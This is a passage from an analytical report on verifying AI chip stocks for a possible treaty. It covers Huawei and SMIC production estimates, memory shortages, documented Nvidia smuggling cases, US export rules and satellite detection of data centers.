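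The margin also depends on when counting begins. If China's stock grew at the same rate as the world's, 2.6-fold a year, and the percentage error held steady, the worst-case margin of 1.87 million H100e would grow to about 4.9 million in a year. If makers registered every new chip, the margin would stop growing.

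## Chips made in China: Huawei and SMIC

Outsiders have no records for Huawei, China's largest designer of AI chips, comparable to Nvidia's revenue reports or Taiwan's customs records. Huawei is private and does not publish sales of its Ascend chips. The Chinese manufacturer SMIC makes most of the new dies, and chips sold inside China do not appear in other countries' trade data.

US policy is part of the reason. Export controls bar Chinese firms from having advanced AI chips made abroad, which forces production into plants inside China, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. The controls limit how many chips China can make, but they also leave allied companies with no record of the chips it does make. Inspections are difficult too. Visits to check exported chipmaking equipment need advance permission from Chinese authorities, can take weeks or months to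 arrange, and take place under escort, according to a letter from members of Congress cited in a 2026 report by the US House Select Committee on the CCP.

Analysts therefore infer Huawei's output from what it needs to make a chip, which is mainly wafers, working dies, memory and packaging.

### From wafer to finished chip

The Dutch government has kept extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines out of China since 2019, so SMIC uses older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines and exposes the same layer several times. This is slower than using EUV and produces less dense circuits. According to a 2026 Epoch AI report on Huawei, SMIC's best mass-production process fits 113 million transistors per square millimeter, half the density of the TSMC process used for Nvidia's new Rubin chips.

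The yield is also low. The best public figures come from CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, which the Washington think tank based partly on interviews with industry and government sources in late 2024 and early 2025. For the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading AI chip in 2025, they imply the following:

1. One wafer holds about 80 dies, each with an area of 666 square millimeters.
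2. About 20% of the dies work fully, which leaves 16.
3. Each 910C needs two dies, so the wafer supplies 8 chips.
4. About 75% of chips survive packaging, which leaves 6.

SMIC was making about 20,000 wafers a month with its 7-nanometer process, which the 910C uses, and aimed for 50,000 by the end of 2025. At 6 chips per wafer, 50,000 wafers a month would give 3.6 million 910Cs a year if SMIC made nothing else. CSIS considers this unlikely because SMIC also has to make smartphone chips and serve other customers.

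Even the yield is disputed. The *Financial Times* reported 40% in February 2025, but CSIS's sources rejected that figure. Wccftech's *Mizuho* quotes the Japanese bank's estimate of about 30%. Someone who knew exactly how many wafers SMIC had used could still misjudge the number of chips by a factor of two.

The count also depends on die size. If defects are spread evenly over the wafer, the yield is e^(−DA), where D is the number of defects per square centimeter and A is the die's area in square centimeters. A 20% yield for the 910C's dies implies a D of about 0.24. With the same D, the yield would be 72% for a Huawei smartphone chip of 137 square millimeters. That is slightly above the 50 to 70% that CSIS reports for SMIC's phone chips, so the formula seems roughly right.

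In 2026 Huawei moved to the Ascend 950, which has two dies of about 400 square millimeters each. About 143 of these dies would fit on a wafer. At the same defect rate as the 910C, 38% of them would work, giving 54 good dies per wafer instead of 16. One wafer would then supply 27 chips before packaging instead of 8. SMIC makes the 950 with a newer process that may have more defects, so the real gain could be smaller. But an analyst who assumed that SMIC was still making 910Cs could miss most of the output.

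Records of equipment sales are less useful than they might be because tools can move between plants after they are sold. According to CSIS, SMIC had enough lithography machines but lacked American tools for etching, deposition and inspection. Around the start of 2025, it obtained them from three other Chinese plants. Two of those plants had told American suppliers that they would use the tools only for less advanced chips.

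### Nearly three million dies for a front company

Besides chips made by SMIC, Huawei used dies made by TSMC, although US rules had cut it off from TSMC in 2020. In October 2024, researchers found that TSMC had made the main processor die inside Huawei's Ascend 910B. According to the House Select Committee on the CCP, TSMC had made nearly three million of these dies for Sophgo, a Chinese design firm that ordered them as its own products and diverted them to Huawei.

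Government officials told CSIS that the total was more than 2 million dies. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, put it above 2.9 million. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* calculates that 2.9 million dies could make 800,000 910B chips, which have one die each, and 1.05 million 910C chips.

At ChinaTalk's conversion rates, a 910B equals about 0.34 H100e and a 910C about 0.77, so the dies were enough for about 1.1 million H100e before packaging losses. That is about eleven times the size of the 100,000-chip project that Scher and Thiergart worried about.

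The case shows that accurate production records can still miss a stockpile. TSMC presumably knew how many dies it had made and which company had ordered them, but it did not know who would end up with them. Epoch AI describes the purchase as about $500 million worth of wafers, so a registry that assigned serial numbers only to finished packages would have missed these dies. Tracking from the wafer onward, as Shavit proposed, would have helped only if someone had also checked what Sophgo did with the wafers.

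The discovery came from examining a chip. Particle.news' *Teardowns Find TSMC and Samsung Parts in Huawei AI Chips* reports that the analysis firm TechInsights also found TSMC dies in the 910C, along with South Korean memory. Taking chips apart can reveal that their stated origin is false, but a few samples do not show how many other such chips exist.

In January 2025 the United States tightened the checks that chip manufacturers must make on their customers. The committee considers the exemptions too broad, and Patel and colleagues believe Huawei still obtains other types of chip from TSMC through shell companies. Under an agreement, checks on allied factories would need to continue even if China opened its own factories to inspection.

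### Why memory was the limit in late 2026

Huawei also built up a stock of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Patel and colleagues estimate that China acquired 13 million HBM stacks, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs at eight stacks each. Samsung supplied 11.4 million of them directly, including 7 million in the month between the US announcing controls in December 2024 and enforcing them. Samsung's accounts should show these sales, but not how many of the stacks reached Huawei.

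Memory then became scarcer than processor dies. SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei had access to enough dies for 1,175,000 chips in 2025 but enough memory for only 805,000. An inspector who counted only finished chips would miss the surplus dies, enough for up to 370,000 chips, which Huawei could quickly turn into finished chips once it had the memory.

China's largest memory maker, CXMT, is trying to fill the gap in high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Epoch AI uses forecasts in which CXMT's HBM production rises from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a month at the end of 2026 and 100,000 a month by the end of 2028. A smaller firm, XMC, adds about a tenth as much. A memory wafer takes about five months to become part of a finished AI chip, so most of the capacity added in late 2026 will show up in chips in 2027. But the House Select Committee on the CCP writes that CXMT has not reached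 mass production of HBM.

Prices and customer reports both point to a shortage:

- In September 2026 Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000) for an Ascend 950DT, the version with faster memory. That was 20 to 50% more than two months earlier, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026), which relays a Reuters report.
- In November, Stan (2026), in *HBM smuggling*, relayed a report by *The Information* that Chinese firms could not make enough HBM and that Huawei had asked some customers to find their own.

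*Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (Liang, 2026) reports that the 910C had sold out in China by August, but strong demand alone could explain that.

HBM was therefore very probably the binding limit on Huawei's production of chips with fast memory in late 2026. It may not have limited production of the 950PR, the version with slower memory. Epoch AI infers from the chip's low bandwidth and a photograph that it uses something closer to smartphone memory, which CXMT makes in large quantities. Shan and Patel (2026) tested a 950PR and call its memory HBM in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*. Huawei's software also labels the memory HBM, but that label is weak evidence of how Huawei's supplier built it.

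Epoch AI estimates that half of the Ascends made in 2026 are 950PRs. If 950PRs don't contain normal HBM, inspectors checking Huawei's figures can't count HBM stacks to set an upper limit on how many 950PRs the company could have made.

### What the output estimates count

The published estimates for 2025 differ by a factor of four:

| Source | Date | Method | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
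| US officials, cited by the House Select Committee on the CCP | 2025 | Not published | – | At most about 200,000 chips | – |
| CSIS | Early 2025 | Interviews | – | No annual total; TSMC dies for 1 million 910Cs, or 750,000 after packaging losses | – |
| Mizuho, cited by Wccftech | 2025 | Bank estimate | – | More than 700,000 chips | – |
| Patel and colleagues | September 2025 | Supplies of dies and memory | 507,000 chips | 805,000 chips | Under 1 million without more foreign HBM |
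| Epoch AI | 2026 | Memory supply for each type of chip | – | 800,000 chips | 1.5 million chips (880,000 H100e) |
| Huawei's plans, cited by Particle.news | 2025 | Internal projections | – | About 300,000 910Cs | About 600,000 910Cs; up to 1.6 million dies of all types |

The official figure may be low because it leaves out TSMC's dies. At the yields CSIS gives, SMIC could make enough dies for 200,000 910Cs with about 2,800 wafers a month, or 14% of its 7-nanometer output in early 2025. The figure is therefore plausible for chips made entirely in China, but the officials published no method that would show whether they counted TSMC's dies.

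Some of the confusion comes from mixing up dies and chips. Huawei projects 1.6 million dies for 2026. At two dies per chip, Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million chips would require 3 million good dies. If a quarter were lost in packaging, Huawei's 1.6 million dies would make only 600,000 two-die chips. The projections also include dies already in stock and rely on Huawei's own assumptions about yield, according to the IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog.

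The forecasts for 2026 also differ in the memory they count. Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to supply enough HBM for only 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. Epoch AI has a similar figure for Chinese HBM but adds three other sources:

| Chips made in 2026 | Source of memory | Median estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| 910C | Foreign stockpile and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
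| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

Epoch AI calls its smuggling figures "highly speculative". Its total has some support from a different kind of source, a *Wall Street Journal* report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascends in 2026. Its close agreement with SemiAnalysis for 2025 is weaker evidence, because Epoch AI takes several of its inputs from SemiAnalysis. SemiAnalysis estimated 653,000 910Cs for 2025, while Huawei's reported plans imply about 300,000.

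Even an exact count of chips would leave their total computing power uncertain. ChinaTalk's tally of 650,000 910Cs made by early 2026 equals 499,000 H100 equivalents if the chips perform as specified. DeepSeek's researchers found that a 910C delivered about 60% of an H100's performance, which would reduce the total to 390,000. Shan and Patel write that only a fraction of the 950's dies and memory stacks meet the intended specification, so Huawei sells many versions with different numbers of working cores. Inspectors would have to test each version separately.

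### The Ascend 950 in use

The Ascend 950 is weak for a new chip. According to Epoch AI, it is about half as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. Nvidia's B300 is almost seven times as fast as the Ascend 950 in 4-bit arithmetic. The 950DT version comes closer to the B300 on memory bandwidth, with 4 terabytes per second against 8. This helps it run models for users, because generating text requires repeatedly reading the model's parameters from memory.

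Huawei makes up for some of this by connecting more chips. It planned to ship systems of up to 8,192 chips in late 2026, while Nvidia's standard rack has 72. Epoch AI notes that distant chips in a system this large must share links, so the system's performance depends heavily on the software and the task. Measured in H100e, Huawei's total output in 2026 would still be less than 4% of Nvidia's.

On December 1, 2026, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek released the code it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's Ascend chips. DeepSeek said Ascend 950 hardware was already handling substantial user traffic, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). During a two-hour sample, requests averaged about 98,000 tokens (words or parts of words). The median wait for the first token of an answer was 277 milliseconds, and the rest followed at about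 138 tokens per second.

凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026) adds that the chips were 950DTs and that 97.2% of the input was already stored from earlier requests. The chips therefore had to process only about 2,800 new tokens per request. According to Chu's *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* (2026), DeepSeek said its operations had proved that Ascend could provide AI services to the highest standard.

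The figures are good evidence that the 950DT can serve many users, but they do not show that it can train a leading model. DeepSeek earlier tried to train a model on Ascend chips but, according to Epoch AI, could not complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site. Shan and Patel now describe Huawei's software as mature and expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei by 2027 or 2028.

A secret project might not need Ascends for every stage of training. Chips that are good at running models for users could also generate the attempts used in reinforcement learning, even if they are poor at other stages of training.

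### Lithography and new plants

Lithography limits Huawei in the longer term. Epoch AI expects SMIC to remain at roughly the 5-nanometer level until at least the end of the decade, because Chinese EUV machines will probably not be ready before then.

China has made progress, however. According to the website *Intelligence Portal*, Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen had finished a prototype EUV machine, with the first working chips expected between 2028 and 2030. The site notes that the Dutch firm ASML took about five years to get from a prototype to volume production. Huawei has research centers for chipmaking tools in Shanghai and Shenzhen, and CSIS cites a report that the company is investing $1.66 billion in the Shanghai center.

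Huawei also plans to stack layers of processor circuits, which would raise density without EUV. Epoch AI does not expect this in an Ascend chip until 2030.

Inspectors could use ASML's records to account for EUV machines, but this would not help them find a secret plant making Ascend chips, which SMIC already produces without EUV. Records of DUV machines would help more, though China has bought many of them. China accounted for 70% of ASML's DUV sales in 2024, up from 26% in 2022, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP. Most of these machines can legitimately make ordinary chips.

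The number of plants to watch is also growing. The committee cites a Reuters report that another Chinese manufacturer, Huali, is preparing a 7-nanometer line in Shanghai. Patel and colleagues believe Huawei owns and operates a network of plants, and cite reports that these could together produce more than SMIC.

### Less to hide now, fewer outside checks later

Huawei makes so few Ascends that a large secret cluster would use up much of its output. A cluster equivalent to 100,000 Nvidia H100s would take about 198,000 Ascend 950s, or 62% of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Chinese companies are already short of chips and might notice if so many disappeared. The cluster would also need more buildings and electricity than an equally powerful cluster of newer Nvidia chips, since Huawei's hardware is less efficient.

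A small cluster would be much easier to supply. One of Scher and Thiergart's sites, with 5,000 H100e, would need about 9,900 Ascend 950s, less than 1% of the chips Huawei made in 2026. No outside estimate of Huawei's production is nearly precise enough to reveal that so few chips are missing. Huawei's weakness therefore offers some protection against a secret project on the scale of a leading developer's, but very little against a violation of a strict limit like the one in MIRI's draft treaty.

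The protection will also weaken as Chinese memory production grows. Epoch AI expects Huawei's output from Chinese HBM alone to reach about 1 million H100e in 2028, roughly 1% of Nvidia's. But in a deliberately optimistic scenario for Chinese memory, that output could reach 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030. A 10% error in an estimate of Huawei's output would be 88,000 H100e in 2026, but 1.2 to 1.8 million in 2030 under that scenario.

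Epoch AI estimates that about a third of the Huawei Ascend chips made in 2026 contain foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM), so the memory sellers' records give at least a rough idea of how many Huawei could make. Those records will no longer help if Chinese memory replaces the foreign supply. Huawei is due to present its own HBM design at a conference in February 2027, according to すまほん!!'s *米規制で入手しにくい部品を自前で。ファーウェイ、AI用メモリー「HBM」新設計* (2026). Foreign equipment suppliers' records would similarly become less useful if Chinese chipmaking tools replaced theirs.

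China's domestic production might still be a small share of the world total in 2030, but even a small share would matter under a freeze on AI development, so losing outside records would be a serious problem. It would be better to start counting these chips while foreign suppliers can still check some of the figures.

### What inspectors would have to see in China

Outsiders disagree most about yield, stocks and plants, so access to SMIC's front gate would not be enough. Inspectors would need evidence on at least five points:

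- How many wafers each plant starts for each type of Ascend die, and how many dies pass testing. If SMIC used 20,000 wafers a month for the 910C, the difference between a 20% and a 40% yield would be 1.44 million chips a year.
- How many dies are in storage, including any left from TSMC. Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to use up the TSMC dies by mid-2026, but only packaging records and a search of the warehouses could confirm it.
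- How many HBM stacks CXMT, XMC and any new producers make, and which chip designers receive them. Huawei has Chinese competitors that need HBM too, so a national total would not show its share.
- What memory the 950PR contains, and how many units of it Huawei receives. If it is a special design, inspectors could count it almost as easily as HBM. If it is ordinary smartphone memory, CXMT's total output would reveal little.
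- How many chips leave the packaging plants, with serial numbers, and how many fail there.

Access to memory plants would be especially useful while HBM is the scarcest part. As the shortage eases, SMIC's die counts would matter more.

Inspectors would also need a complete list of plants that could make Ascend dies, including Huawei's own. MIRI's draft bans production at unmonitored plants, but the ban would work only for plants the inspectors knew about. Foreign equipment makers could help compile the list from their sales and service records, though inspectors would have to check where the machines are now.

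## Smuggled chips: what court cases and trade records show

Smuggled Nvidia chips should be easier to trace than Huawei's, because an American company recorded the first sale of each one. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and smugglers have evaded the rules on a growing scale. These smuggling cases are the best real test of whether supply-chain evidence reveals missing chips. So far it has revealed some very large losses, often a year or more after they happened, and nobody knows how much smuggling remains undetected.

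### Estimating what never became public

Epoch AI collected public allegations that smugglers diverted chips in 2024 and 2025. The 12 cases involve about 157,000 chips, with the computing power of about 282,000 H100s. Two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, account for almost 90% of that computing power.

The median estimate for all smuggling through 2025 is much higher, at 660,000 H100e, or roughly a third of China's computing power. The 90% interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. These figures combine two models, and the main one starts from the list of cases:

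1. Discount each case for the chance that the chips never reached China. The Super Micro case counts for between half and all of its alleged value, and Megaspeed for anything from nothing to the full amount.
2. Take off about 20% for inaccurate reporting.
3. Divide by the share of smuggling that becomes public. The median assumption is 25%, with a range of 10 to 80%.

With middle values, the first two steps reduce 282,000 H100e to about 153,000. Dividing by a detection rate of 25% gives about 610,000, fairly close to the simulation's median of 530,000. A rate of 80% gives 190,000 and a rate of 10% gives 1.5 million, very close to the model's 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Nearly all the uncertainty therefore comes from the detection rate. Epoch AI based that rate partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, since nobody has measured it for chips.

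The other model multiplies the number of sellers inside China (38 to 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each one sells in a year (about 200 to 12,000), then adds about a fifth for buyers who arrange their own imports. This gives a median of 700,000 H100e and a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

Epoch AI combined the models by averaging their simulated results, which narrows the range. The combined low end of 290,000 is higher than the low end of either model. The narrower range is reasonable if the two models' errors are independent, but both use some of the same press reports, so the true range is probably wider.

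### How much of the smuggling is visible

Public allegations cover nearly 300,000 H100e, about 45% of the median estimate of smuggling and less than 20% of the upper one. If the lower estimate of 290,000 is right, they cover nearly all of it.

The 45% is a rough figure and probably too high, because it counts every alleged chip, including those that may never have reached China. With the discounted figure of 153,000, the visible share falls to 23%. That is close to the 25% assumed in the main model, so it mostly reflects that assumption. The model based on sellers is a more independent check, and it gives a share of 22%, with a range from 7% to 67%.

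Serial numbers would let treaty inspectors measure what share of undeclared chips is already known. If they found 1,000 undeclared chips in China and 250 were already on a list of diverted chips, the list would cover about 25% of all undeclared chips there. This works only if inspectors are equally likely to find listed and unlisted chips, but that is a much weaker assumption than supposing that chip smuggling is detected at the same rate as tax evasion.

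### Listings, tenders and customs data

Other researchers have used different records. In a working paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, Grunewald and Fist (2025) estimated total chip smuggling for 2024. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit trade, looked for individual purchases and shipments.

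| Source | Evidence | Period | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | Press reports and 132 online listings | 2024 | Median of about 140,000 chips, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| C4ADS | Chinese procurement records | July 2025 to mid-January 2026 | At least 56 chips, worth $1.7 million |
| C4ADS | Southeast Asian trade data | 2023 to 2025 | 50 shipments to Hong Kong and mainland China, worth about $13.4 million |

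The CNAS median is close to Epoch AI's 2024 estimate of 169,000 chips, but the agreement is weak evidence because one of Epoch AI's models is based heavily on the CNAS paper. The online listings implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. Grunewald and Fist call these data patchy and probably unreliable. Sellers can exaggerate their stock, and several may advertise the same chips. Listings also exclude chips that brokers sell privately.

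In October 2023, the same two researchers gave even odds that a concerted effort would smuggle more than 12,500 chips in 2024. Their later median estimate for that year was 11 times as high, so a treaty probably shouldn't rely on forecasts of how many chips will be smuggled.

The C4ADS findings are much better documented but cover far fewer chips. The chips in its procurement sample cost about $30,000 each, and at that price the 50 shipments would have contained about 450 chips. Adding the 56 chips from the procurement records brings the total to about 0.1% of the 466,000 in Epoch AI's median estimate for 2024 and 2025. C4ADS acknowledges that its findings "almost certainly understate" the problem.

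Procurement records can identify the buyer, the supplier and the chip. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* describes a state research institute that bought four Nvidia A100s from a supplier that was not an authorized Nvidia distributor. But the record does not show when the chips entered China, and A100s could have arrived legally before October 2022. Many of the restricted chips were also bought in large mixed orders, where they are easy to overlook. Private companies do not publish such records, and neither would a secret government project.

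Trade data can show that a chip crossed a border if it was declared honestly to customs, but not what happened to it afterwards.

Better evidence is scarce partly because few people have both the means and a reason to collect it. Grunewald and Fist point out that exporters risk criminal penalties only for willful violations, so they have little incentive to investigate their customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces the controls, had six export control officers for East, South and Southeast Asia. Chinese law and a US–China agreement also limit its investigations inside China. Researchers traced Western chips to the Russian army, but only because Ukrainian soldiers had recovered Russian equipment.

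### Three cases and how long they took to surface

**Super Micro.** In March 2026 US prosecutors indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro for allegedly diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). Prosecutors allege that employees sold servers worth $2.5 billion to an intermediary, which sent most of them to China through brokers. The indictment explicitly places only $510 million worth in China, all from April and May 2025.

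The public therefore learned of these shipments about ten months later. Officials had become suspicious earlier. According to Epoch AI, BIS put a hold on shipments to the intermediary long before the indictment. Prosecutors say the intermediary could not have stored or used so many servers. A treaty inspectorate could look for the same warning sign by comparing each buyer's purchases with the space and power in its data centers.

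Megaspeed is a Singaporean company that rents out computing power. Bloomberg reported that it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, while Nvidia's own inventory of its sites found about 86,000. That leaves about 50,000 chips unaccounted for. Inspectors would do the same calculation, called a material balance, for a whole country.

A shortfall like this does not prove diversion, because chips take time to install. Epoch AI separately estimates that about a fifth of the computing power sold worldwide by the end of 2025 was not yet running. Megaspeed's gap of 37% is large, but the company was growing quickly, so installation delays could explain part of it.

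The Commerce Department began examining Megaspeed in 2024, after its monitoring raised concerns, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Justice Department Leads Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Chip Sales* (2026). Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) reports that Nvidia continued to supply the company until June 2025. The government did not confirm a criminal investigation until November 2026, at least about two years after it first had concerns.

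*Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a *New York Times* report that the Commerce inquiry stalled after Nvidia's lawyer intervened. If so, officials, rather than a lack of evidence, caused the delay. C4ADS adds that Megaspeed's ultimate owners may have ties to China, though this would not show that the company diverted any chips.

**Inspur's US subsidiary.** In 2023 the United States put the Chinese server maker Inspur on its Entity List, a trade blacklist, but left out its Californian subsidiary, Aivres. *Nvidia chip export loophole clouds US-China AI summit talks* (Pao, 2026) summarizes the *New York Times*'s finding that Aivres's technology exports to Southeast Asia from April 2024 to February 2026 were worth at least $5.6 billion. Computers containing Nvidia's Blackwell chips accounted for over $3 billion of that. The *Times* also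 found that Chinese customers, including ByteDance and Alibaba, ultimately used the servers.

This was a gap in the rules rather than ordinary smuggling. Nvidia said it did not support diversion and sold only to partners that worked with it to follow the law. Reporters pieced the network together from thousands of shipping records, company documents, contracts and visits. They published in September 2026, 29 months after the exports they described began. Press reports also name Aivres as a supplier to Megaspeed, according to Epoch AI.

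The delays would be a serious problem for a treaty, because a state could finish a training run in a few months, well before evidence like this became public. The Super Micro and Megaspeed cases each involve more than 100,000 H100e, as much as the whole 20-site project that Scher and Thiergart worried about. Many other cases may never have surfaced. If the upper estimate of 1.6 million H100e is right, the unreported chips would amount to about nine more cases the size of Super Micro.

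### Location checks, cameras and auditors

Avellar and Grunewald looked for checks that the United States could introduce within about a year. The cheapest check measures how long a chip takes to answer a trusted server. Light travels 300 km in a millisecond and the signal has to go there and back, so a chip that answers within t milliseconds can be at most 150 × t km from the server. If a chip that is supposedly in Malaysia answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it is within 1,500 km and can't be in mainland China. A slow answer proves little, because network congestion can cause the same delay as distance.

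Under a treaty, this check would quickly show when a declared chip had left the country or stopped responding. In the Megaspeed case, a register of unresponsive chips might have revealed a shortfall within weeks. But the check is not precise enough to distinguish a declared building from a secret one in the same city.

An auditor could also inspect a data center by remote video, directing a person with a camera around the building and asking to see particular racks. This costs less than a visit, but an operator could stage the scene or use AI to fake the video, so it would be a poor way to settle a serious suspicion. Treaty inspectors could still use it for routine counts at sites they had already visited.

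On-site audits give the best evidence but cost the most, so Avellar and Grunewald would save them for high-risk exports and for cases where a cheaper check had found something odd. One visit is not enough, however. A broker told reporters that an order of 2,400 H100s was so large that it triggered a mandatory inspection by Nvidia staff, who wanted to see that the equipment was properly installed. The chips were for a customer in China. Treaty inspectors would need to return at short notice and compare serial numbers with the seller's records.

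Exporters can also check who owns a customer before selling to it. Such a check might have linked Aivres to Inspur, but it does not reveal what a buyer does later. For a treaty, ownership checks would help most in detecting purchases through front companies, like the one that obtained TSMC dies for Huawei.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would make some of these checks compulsory for exported chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in March 2026, by 42 votes to 0 according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025). On December 3, Senator Tim Scott agreed to add it to the annual defense bill. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that this was the last approval it needed to be included. Congress had not yet passed the defense bill at that point, though it has passed one every year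 for more than half a century.

The committee's version gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism that can show whether someone has diverted a chip. The department could choose location signals, on-site audits or another method. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the text calls only for "periodic" audits, which need not be random or unannounced. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the objection seems right, because a cheater who knows the date of an audit can prepare for it.

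The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, says Nvidia staff told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

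Nvidia's recent actions support Foster's account. In *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs*, Dille (2026) reported an expansion of Nvidia's compliance work on November 30. As part of the expansion, Nvidia will require companies outside the United States that specialize in renting out AI chips to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for US government audits.

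The act would help a treaty mainly by providing an up-to-date record of American chips abroad. The record would not cover chips inside the United States or chips made in China, and it would miss many that had left the country before the rules took effect. Foster also plans a stricter bill under which an advanced GPU would need a valid license before it could connect. This requirement would closely resemble the compliance locks that Baker and colleagues propose, and it would make a stolen chip much less useful.

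### The rule on overseas data centers

Chinese companies can also use American chips without importing them, by renting computing power abroad. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, restricts this. According to BIS (2026), the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing controls.

According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters need a license if they know that chips will go to a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals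 about 760 H100s.

Data centers that share work over a network count as one, so an operator can't avoid the rule by spreading chips among linked sites. Data centers that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a license. The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts many American-owned users.

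License applications would help treaty inspectors estimate how much computing power China rents by identifying data centers that work for Chinese companies. The threshold of 760 H100s is also much lower than the thousands of chips in Baker and colleagues' design. But the applications would provide no information about chips inside China, and the rule depends on what an exporter knows about its customers.

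The legal definition of smuggling also keeps changing. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chips bound for China, so a shipment that was almost certainly illegal one year may get a license the next. A treaty would need to count the chips whether or not their export was legal.

### How a secret state project would differ

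Smugglers leave traces because they run businesses. Selling restricted chips is legal within China, so brokers there can advertise and talk to reporters. One of Epoch AI's two models depends on such evidence. A state collecting chips for a secret project would not need to advertise and could stop others from talking about the trade.

A government could also suppress official records. C4ADS found its 56 chips because Chinese institutions had published their purchases, but a government could keep a secret project's orders out of the procurement system and falsify its own customs data. If it used Chinese-made chips, there would be no foreign seller and no border crossing to record. The assumed detection rate of 25% is therefore probably too high for a state project, especially one that relies on domestic chips.

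In other ways, treaty inspectors would have an advantage over export investigators. BIS works mostly from outside China, while treaty inspectors could have the right to visit Chinese data centers, read serial numbers and compare them with the sales records of Nvidia and its distributors. They could also repeat the Megaspeed calculation for every large importer, instead of waiting for a journalist or a prosecutor to do it.

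The Chinese government might also become more helpful under a treaty. It now has little reason to stop smugglers, since they bring in chips that Chinese companies want. But if it had promised to declare every chip in the country, unreported private stocks would put it in breach. An amnesty could then lead private owners to declare many of these chips. Smuggled chips that the government itself had acquired would be much harder to recover, since the only people with complete records of them might be the officials running the secret project.

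## Satellite images, heat and electricity

A state has to put its undeclared chips in a building that can power and cool them. A verifier can look for that building without knowing whether the chips were smuggled, made domestically or left out of the first declaration. The search can also give earlier warning than trade records, because a big data center is visible from orbit during construction.

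Verifiers would have little trouble noticing the biggest data centers. Stargate Abilene, a campus in Texas that serves OpenAI, needs more land than 450 soccer fields, a few thousand construction workers and about two years of building, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. A few thousand chips in an existing factory or military base are much harder to find, and satellite images and electricity records are unlikely to reveal them reliably.

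### Buildings, fans and substations

Optical satellites record reflected sunlight, as an ordinary camera does. Their resolution is the width of ground that one pixel covers. Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites photograph most land about every five days at a resolution of 10 meters. The images are free for anyone to use and sharp enough to show that someone has cleared a large plot or put a roof on a big building.

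Identifying the building takes sharper images. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* gives the necessary resolution as 50 centimeters or better for most features, and better than 30 centimeters for the small fans on some cooling units. Companies sell satellite images for about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer. Even at $15, imaging all of China once would cost about $144 million. A government could afford that occasionally, and the major powers have their own satellites, but analysts would still have to know what to look for in millions of square kilometers.

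Data centers look a lot like warehouses from above. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes three features that together distinguish a modern AI data center:

- **Cooling equipment.** AI chips produce so much heat that the cooling units usually extend onto the roof or the ground outside. Most are rectangular, with fans on top.
- **Backup generators.** These are usually diesel machines in rows of identical boxes next to the building.
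- **A substation.** This connects the site to the grid. In the United States it is usually an open lot full of electrical equipment. In China it is often inside a building, although the cables coming out are visible.

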